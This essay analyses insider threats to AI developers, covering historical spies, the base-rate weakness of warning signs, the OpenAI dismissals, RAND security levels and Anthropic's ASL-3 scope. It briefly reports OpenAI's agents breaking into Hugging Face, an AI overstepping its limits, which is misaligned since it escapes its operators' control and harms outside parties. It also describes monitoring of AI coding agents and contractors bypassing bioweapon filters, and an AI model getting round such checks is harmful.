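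The FBI had one good chance to catch Robert Hanssen through a warning sign. In August 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer, and reported this and other suspicions to a supervisor. The supervisor dismissed the report, partly because the FBI had no procedure for passing such reports on. Hanssen spied, with breaks, until 2001.

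He was also careless with secrets. He told people about Soviet sources they had no reason to know about, broke into colleagues' computer files, and tried to install password-cracking software on an FBI machine, saying he was trying to connect a colour printer. Nobody recorded these breaches in his personnel or security file. The inspectors judged that the breaches showed he was unfit to handle sensitive information, though not necessarily that he was a spy. The FBI could have acted on them without suspecting him of espionage.

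Hanssen also searched the FBI's case system for his own name and address to see whether he was under investigation. The system logged searches, but the FBI did not review the log unless someone alleged wrongdoing. A search for one's own address is much better evidence than a dour manner, because an innocent employee would rarely run one.

Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, was an admired employee. The DoD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) includes a photograph of her receiving a certificate of distinction from George Tenet, then deputy director of central intelligence. Cuba recruited her in 1984, while she worked at the Justice Department, and she joined the agency the next year. RAND lists her under bribes and cooperation, but these dates also make her a planted applicant.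 Her managers had no earlier, loyal period at the agency to compare her behaviour with.

According to The Washington Times (2003), Montes came under suspicion in 1994, but investigators could not prove anything and she kept spying for years. Censors blacked out most of the conclusions in the summary of the Defense Department's review, so the public record does not show which signs her agency had or why they did not expose her sooner. The review praises the investigation after she became a suspect. She had reportedly trained in Cuba to defeat polygraph tests before she joined the agency.

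### The wrong man

After arresting Ames, the FBI kept looking for another, more damaging spy, who turned out to be Hanssen. It believed early on that the spy worked at the CIA and settled on an officer there whom the press later identified as Brian Kelley. The inspectors called the initial choice understandable. An extensive investigation then found no conclusive evidence against Kelley. The FBI squad still became more convinced that he was the spy, partly because of his "ambiguous and sometimes suspicious behavior", although anyone whom investigators watch for years will do something ambiguous.

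The squad also trusted its choice of Kelley because it believed the selection process was objective and scientific. A security team with a scoring tool could easily make the same mistake. The FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented Kelley as a major spy, although several senior managers doubted that conclusion. He escaped charges because the FBI obtained information identifying Hanssen in late 2000, while prosecutors were still reviewing the case. The FBI later exonerated him.

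The error harmed others besides Kelley. During the search, the FBI did not open a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees. In 1999 Hanssen came across the Kelley investigation on the FBI's computer system and contacted the Russians again. He said he did so partly to save the innocent man by warning them, but he also needed money, so that explanation is probably incomplete.

False suspicion can also discourage later inquiries. The CIA Inspector General wrote that counterintelligence at the agency had never recovered its legitimacy after the "excesses" of James Angleton, who left the CIA in 1974. After Ames's arrest, FBI managers proposed random polygraph tests, but their superiors refused, largely because they feared false positives. The National Research Council's figures show that this fear was justified. But the FBI also did not use financial disclosure, the measure that Hanssen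 said would have deterred him most.

### Why lists of signs are weak evidence

Like CERT's models, the lists and the critical pathway are based mostly on people who were caught, with no loyal colleagues for comparison. Of the 24 convicted spies in the adjudicators' handbook, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. But if, hypothetically, 10 per cent of loyal staff did too, a company with two recruits among 5,000 employees would have about 500 loyal people with such difficulties and at most two recruits. The medical experts whom the CIA Inspector General consulted rejected alcohol abuse as a predictor of espionage for the same reason.

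Samples of caught spies also overrepresent those who showed visible signs. Colleagues noticed Ames's money because he spent it openly, whereas a spy who left hers in a foreign account would be less likely to be caught and included in the sample. Researchers also collect many signs after an arrest, when a colleague may remember an ordinary argument as sinister.

Automated detection has a similar weakness, because researchers rarely have real insiders to test it on. Many use artificial records from CERT that simulate the logins, emails and file copying of a company's staff. One popular version has 70 insiders among 1,000 simulated employees, and another has five among 4,000. If the hypothetical screen with 5 per cent false alarms were run on the first version, about 55 per cent of the people it flagged would be insiders. On the second, about 2 per cent would be. A vendor could therefore report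 either figure for the same software, so a buyer should ask how many insiders the test data contained and whether they were real.

A fair test would apply a list of signs to a whole workforce, wait several years and count how many flagged people turned out to be spies. Spies are so rare that most employers would find none. The National Research Council found good theoretical reasons to combine the polygraph with other screening methods, but no serious research on whether such combinations work.

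### Which signs fail at an AI company

Some signs that stand out in a government office are ordinary at an AI developer. A CIA officer on a modest salary who bought a house with cash should have attracted questions, but an engineer may do the same after selling shares in her employer. The company knows what it paid her but cannot see her bank account, so it would struggle to tell whether the money came from shares or from a handler.

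Late work and remote logins are common when a training run may fail at any hour. Browsing other teams' documents is part of research, and many engineers have broad access because access controls did not keep up with the company's growth. Contact with foreigners is unavoidable in a field with international conferences and open publications.

Other signs would still work. Few honest employees have their badges scanned at the office while they are abroad, as Linwei Ding did, or visit an executive meeting room they are not authorised to use, as prosecutors allege Abdulrahman Alfozan did. Even fewer copy a checkpoint to a private account. However, these acts tend to occur after the insider has started collecting material. Debts and grievances may appear years before a theft, but they are common among honest employees too.

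### Suspicion by nationality

Foreign relatives are a weak warning sign. CERT found that in 22 of 29 thefts for foreign beneficiaries, the beneficiary was in the insider's country of birth. That figure covers only people who stole, so it doesn't show how likely an employee with relatives abroad is to steal. If 1,000 of the company's 5,000 employees had family in the country concerned, and both recruits were among them, the other 998 would still be loyal.

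The US Justice Department's China Initiative shows the risk of organising a government's work around one country. The department started it in 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade-secret theft, but also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties. In 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, after a jury failed to reach a verdict. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT. Prosecutors had charged neither man with spying. The department ended the programme the following month, and the official in charge acknowledged that it had created a harmful perception of bias.

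The US Justice Department also won convictions during the years of its China Initiative, including that of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to obtain aviation secrets by cultivating companies' engineers. The case rested on his actions, and the evidence would have been as strong without the initiative.

Suspicion can also distort the evidence. The National Research Council reported indications that truthful people may respond to a polygraph as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe them guilty. An interviewer who has already decided that someone is guilty could have the same effect.

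### Dissent and the OpenAI dismissals

A critic who shares information with outsiders can also resemble a disloyal employee. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people for mishandling "sensitive information". The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* names them, citing the Wall Street Journal, as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had recently written publicly about the dangers of AI, and Balesni had put the chance that it kills all humans above 10 per cent.

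OpenAI says its investigation found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has given no details of what the three researchers shared, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

The researchers believe OpenAI fired them for putting safety first. Korbak was the company's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he took this to imply he had leaked intellectual property,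 which he denies. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the researchers say he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

Neither account can be checked without the messages and the rules that applied to them. OpenAI has an interest in calling the matter a breach of trust, and the researchers have an interest in calling it retaliation. Korbak's view of the motive is an inference. In September he wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, which suggests the company tolerated criticism then. Both sides could be partly right if OpenAI enforced a genuine rule more strictly against people it found troublesome.

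Nobody has publicly accused the three of working for a foreign service or a competitor. A company has reason to check who receives its internal material, because RAND warns that a recruiter may pose as someone who wants AI to advance more slowly, but OpenAI had brought in METR as an evaluator. In such a case, it is useful to ask what an employee sent, to whom, and whether the rules allowed it. Her opinion of the company adds little, since a recruited employee has good reason to hide her disagreements, and Hanssen was known for his anti-communism.

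Wang warned that remaining staff would take the dismissals as a sign that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. If colleagues believe her, the company will hear less criticism, and an engineer who fears dismissal for an unauthorised conversation may also hide an approach from someone posing as a consultant.

### Signs as reasons to help or to ask

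A weak warning sign can still justify a response that takes little effort and does no harm. Doctors often use imperfect screening tests because a more accurate test can follow a positive result. The National Research Council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up, and advised that a failed polygraph should lead only to further investigation, never directly to action against an employee.

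An AI company is better placed when a colleague reports undeclared payments or an odd work pattern, because it can look at its own records. Suppose it checks whether each of the 250 wrongly flagged employees has read or copied checkpoints without a work reason, and this clears 98 per cent of them, leaving five loyal people. If the check also keeps four-fifths of the flagged recruits, about one in five of the people left on the list is a recruit. The check works because it uses different evidence from the original signs, as the comparison of Ames's deposits with his meetings did. It would miss a recruit who has so far only written reports.

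Signs of distress are reasons to help whether or not the person is a risk. Ames said he first thought of espionage when a divorce and debts threatened to bankrupt him. After his drinking in Mexico City alarmed his superiors, the CIA gave him one counselling session and no further treatment. Nobody can know whether a loan or proper care would have changed his mind, and his own account of his motives may be self-serving. But offering financial advice to 250 employees in difficulty would help most of them, whereas interrogating them would give them all a grievance.

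The inspectors' judgement of Hanssen implies that security breaches should lead to a change in access. If someone repeatedly mishandles secrets, a manager can move him to other work without calling him a spy, and can reverse the decision if she was wrong. She should accuse him only if she has evidence that few innocent people would produce.

Someone also has to keep the reports, since nobody acted on the one about Hanssen's cash. A company could record who reported what, who looked into it and what they found, and let the employee answer before anyone acts against her. It should delete reports that an inquiry has explained, so that an old suspicion does not count against a loyal engineer in every later search.

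## What does listing human routes change in the security required of AI labs?

RAND built its catalogue to work out which defences a company needs, so including bribery or blackmail can require defences it would otherwise skip. It adds fewer than one might expect, because a company already needs many of the same defences against a dishonest engineer acting for herself. The extra defences mostly concern recruiters, threats and investors.

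### From a score to a requirement

RAND ties each defence to the weakest attacker grade that scores above 1, so defences against bribery and extortion start at SL3, and those against planted applicants and hostile investors start at SL4.

A small change in a score could change what a security level requires. If the experts had given OC2 a 2 for bribery instead of a 1, SL2 would have needed defences against bribed employees. The LAPSUS$ case is some reason for a higher score, because RAND also counts capable hacker groups in OC2 when they run untargeted attacks, and the group's open offers to staff reasonably fit that description. But the rule is a starting point, and RAND also considered how measures interact and how many layers of defence a company needs, and settled the levels through repeated consultation with experts.

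SL2's threat model excludes insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could meet every SL2 requirement and still lose its weights to one bribed engineer. Some of those requirements would hinder her, because the company must keep weights only on servers, log every sensitive interaction and track copies across its network.

Even if RAND deleted all five human vectors, SL3 would still have to stop an employee who steals for herself, because OC3 includes her. RAND adds that measures against such employees also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as staff. Labs would therefore still have to limit access, but it would be much harder to justify requiring them to vet investors, test employees' integrity and protect staff from threats.

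### Which measures meet which route

The table lists the main staff-related measures at each level, and each level also includes the measures from the levels below it. The last two columns are inferences from what each measure does.

| Level | Measure | Human vector it mainly meets | Must someone spot the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Fewer people with access to the weights | Bribery, extortion, planted applicants | No |
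| SL3 | Software interfaces that make copying hard | Bribery, extortion, planted applicants | No |
| SL3 | Approval by more than one person | Bribery, extortion, planted applicants | No |
| SL3 | Monitoring of weight access, which staff know about | Bribery | Partly |
| SL3 | A programme for reporting security risks | Bribery, extortion | Yes, or she must come forward |
| SL3 | An insider-threat programme | Bribery, planted applicants | Yes |
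| SL4 | An advanced insider-threat programme and occasional integrity tests | Bribery, planted applicants | Yes |
| SL4 | Vetting of investors and others with influence | Leverage over the company | Yes |
| SL4 | A security team that can hold out against other departments | Approved access | No |
| SL5 | Supervised access for everyone | Bribery, extortion, planted applicants | No |
| SL5 | Protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material | Extortion | No |

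Two vectors score above 1 at OC3, extortion at 4 and approved access at 2, but the measures that fit them best appear only above SL3. Personal protection against threats appears at SL5, and a security team with the standing to resist other departments appears at SL4. The delay is easier to justify for extortion than for approved access. Strict access limits make an engineer less worth threatening, and bodyguards are expensive, but leaders who sell access may also be able to waive the limits.

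In its overview of the levels, RAND uses the word "vetting" only for investors and other positions of influence, though an insider-threat programme may well include checks on applicants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who adapt the levels to research ideas, explicitly put insider-threat programmes at the third level and personnel vetting to government standards at the fourth and fifth.

### Controls that work whatever the motive

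Giving fewer people access to the weights reduces the risk from recruited, coerced and planted staff alike. Suppose one employee in 500 would agree to copy the weights if the right person asked. If 1,000 people have access, the chance that at least one of them would agree is about 86 per cent. With 30 people, it is about 6 per cent. The real benefit would be smaller, because an intelligence service could study 30 people much more closely than 1,000 and tailor its approach to each.

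Some experts told RAND that a company cannot secure its weights unless it cuts the number of people with access to them to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that copy-resistant interfaces can ease this conflict.

How much protection a second person's approval gives depends on how the company chooses that person. If two of 50 people with access work for the same intelligence service and the system picks the approver at random, a request from one recruit reaches the other about 2 per cent of the time. If a recruit can pick her own approver, the rule gives almost no protection. Collusion is a realistic problem, since nine of the 48 thefts in CERT's study involved insiders working together. A loyal colleague may also approve a recruit's request because it looks like ordinary work.

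The rule also helps an engineer under threat, because she can truthfully say that she cannot get the files alone. Whoever is threatening her would then have to find and threaten a second employee, which raises the chance that somebody goes to the police.

At SL4, RAND also calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight store. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, giving the company far longer to notice. Experts argued heatedly about such limits, with some thinking them extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others thinking them ineffective and very harmful to it. A limit on the store would also slow an engineer copying weights to a portable drive, which a limit on the company's outgoing network would not. SL4 also bans unauthorised devices.

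Measures that depend on identifying the insider are weaker than access limits, because any screen for rare traitors produces false alarms. They still matter for leaks that access limits miss. For example, an engineer can describe a training method over dinner without touching the weight store, and the company's best chance of finding out is that she or a colleague reports the man who asked.

### Whom Anthropic's standard covers

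Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its stronger set of safeguards AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) limits ASL-3 security to defending against non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders". It excludes sophisticated insiders and state programmes that target the company specifically, including through "insider compromise".

Anthropic's term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it refers to access rather than skill. It means someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. The standard therefore excludes the invented engineer, whose account can read a checkpoint, in all six versions of her story, even the one in which she is careless. It also excludes an engineer without such access if a foreign state recruits her to attack the company. It still covers employees without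 such access who act for themselves or for ordinary criminals.

Anthropic's policy originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the ASL-3 security standard (Anthropic, 2026). A change on 14 May 2025 excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders as separate groups. Anthropic calls this a minor revision, but the standard no longer covers an engineer who has access to the weights and steals them for her own start-up. On this point ASL-3 falls short of RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop disgruntled employees.

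Anthropic has controls against insiders like the invented engineer even though it leaves them out of scope. It requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights, makes privileged cloud users log in again every hour, limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, and blocks the storage of weights outside its own perimeter. The last control alone might have stopped the engineer from using her private storage account. The non-binding plans that Anthropic described in October 2024 added several clearance levels for staff, an insider-threat programme that encourages people to report risks, fake weight files as bait, and sweeps for listening devices. Anthropic said that many of these measures were already in place. It makes the modest and probably honest claim that it works against such insiders, without promising to stop them. It writes that defending against them would take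 security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

Later policies set a higher goal but do not commit developers to reaching it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) stopped setting out lists of controls for future models, which the company had found too rigid. It says a developer should instead argue convincingly that its measures are enough against particular attackers.

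Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps this approach. It recommends that once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, even malicious employees with the highest access should not be able to get significant help from it in causing a catastrophe. The controls should apply to everyone up to the chief executive, which would also address the leader who sells access. For the same level of capability, the policy suggests security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to them on its own. For now it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

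Its own plan for that stage includes keeping logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for security threats, including concerning behaviour by insiders, human or AI. A system that monitors its AI models for misbehaviour gives an idea of the workload. In February, Anthropic reported that for more than 90 per cent of employees this system checked at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that its coding tool made. It flagged about 10,000 items a week, which other AI models filtered and summarised. A researcher read the summaries and around 20 full transcripts. A system that watched people would need a similar filter, with the added problem that a wrong flag would cast suspicion on a colleague.

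In the summer, monitoring after the event still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to rud.is' blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

An insider who can use an unrestricted model may not need to steal its weights, and limits on copying files don't prevent that use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. They used models outside their assigned work, and the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. An outsider's tip exposed them in April 2026, much as a tip exposed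 Linwei Ding at Google. The contractors took no weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

OpenAI trains its staff about spies, which helps against the recruiters that ASL-3 leaves out of scope, and Google compares logins with badge scans, which can expose an absent employee. But these practices don't show which insiders either company would claim to withstand.

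### Talent, speed and clearances

Strict security could drive away the people a company most needs. An engineer who dislikes integrity tests or travel rules can join a competitor that has neither. When protecting weights, a company can reduce this risk by applying the strictest rules only to the few people with direct access. If 30 of 5,000 employees need direct access, 99.4 per cent of the staff would see little change. This approach works much less well for research ideas, which many more employees know. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, protecting ideas at the top two levels could mean restricting how researchers travel and communicate.

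Tighter security can also slow research, and experts consulted by RAND argued most about measures at SL4 and SL5 that would harm productivity, collaboration and culture. The pace of algorithmic progress gives a rough way to weigh that slowdown against the risk of theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that pace, a company whose research ran 10 per cent slower for a year would end it 1.2 months behind and need about 11 per cent more computing power to catch up. A rival that stole a full year of such improvements could match the company's performance with about a third of the computing power it needed before. If the company cares only about its lead over that rival, the slowdown is worthwhile when it cuts the yearly chance of such a theft by more than ten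 percentage points.

Nobody knows that chance, and few thefts would yield a whole year's work. The estimate also ignores the public harm from a stolen model, which would favour more security, and the lead lost to honest competitors, which would favour less. It makes sense to start with measures that disrupt researchers little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could probably reach the third level and remain recognisable, but that the fourth and fifth would probably change how it works.

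The third objection is that private firms cannot vet staff as governments do. SL5 requires protection equivalent to that given to the most closely held Top Secret information. RAND says no company can reach SL5 at present and that doing so will probably require help from the national security community. Clearances would also be an awkward remedy, since the United States normally grants them only to citizens and AI companies recruit worldwide. They don't reliably stop betrayal either, as Ames, Hanssen and Montes all spied while they had access to top-secret material.

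An AI company needs no new powers to use the Five Eyes warning about fake recruiters or the FBI's advice on remote applicants, and the FBI can take over when a company finds evidence, as it did at OpenAI. But a company cannot obtain intelligence about a particular person by itself. A counterintelligence service may already know who trained or paid an applicant whose name and degree are genuine.

If the service shared that information, it would have to protect its source, and the company might reject a loyal applicant because of a vague warning she could never see or answer. Limiting this sharing to the few people about to receive direct access to weights would reduce both problems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need the highest security levels to plan personnel security now, because full implementation could take years.
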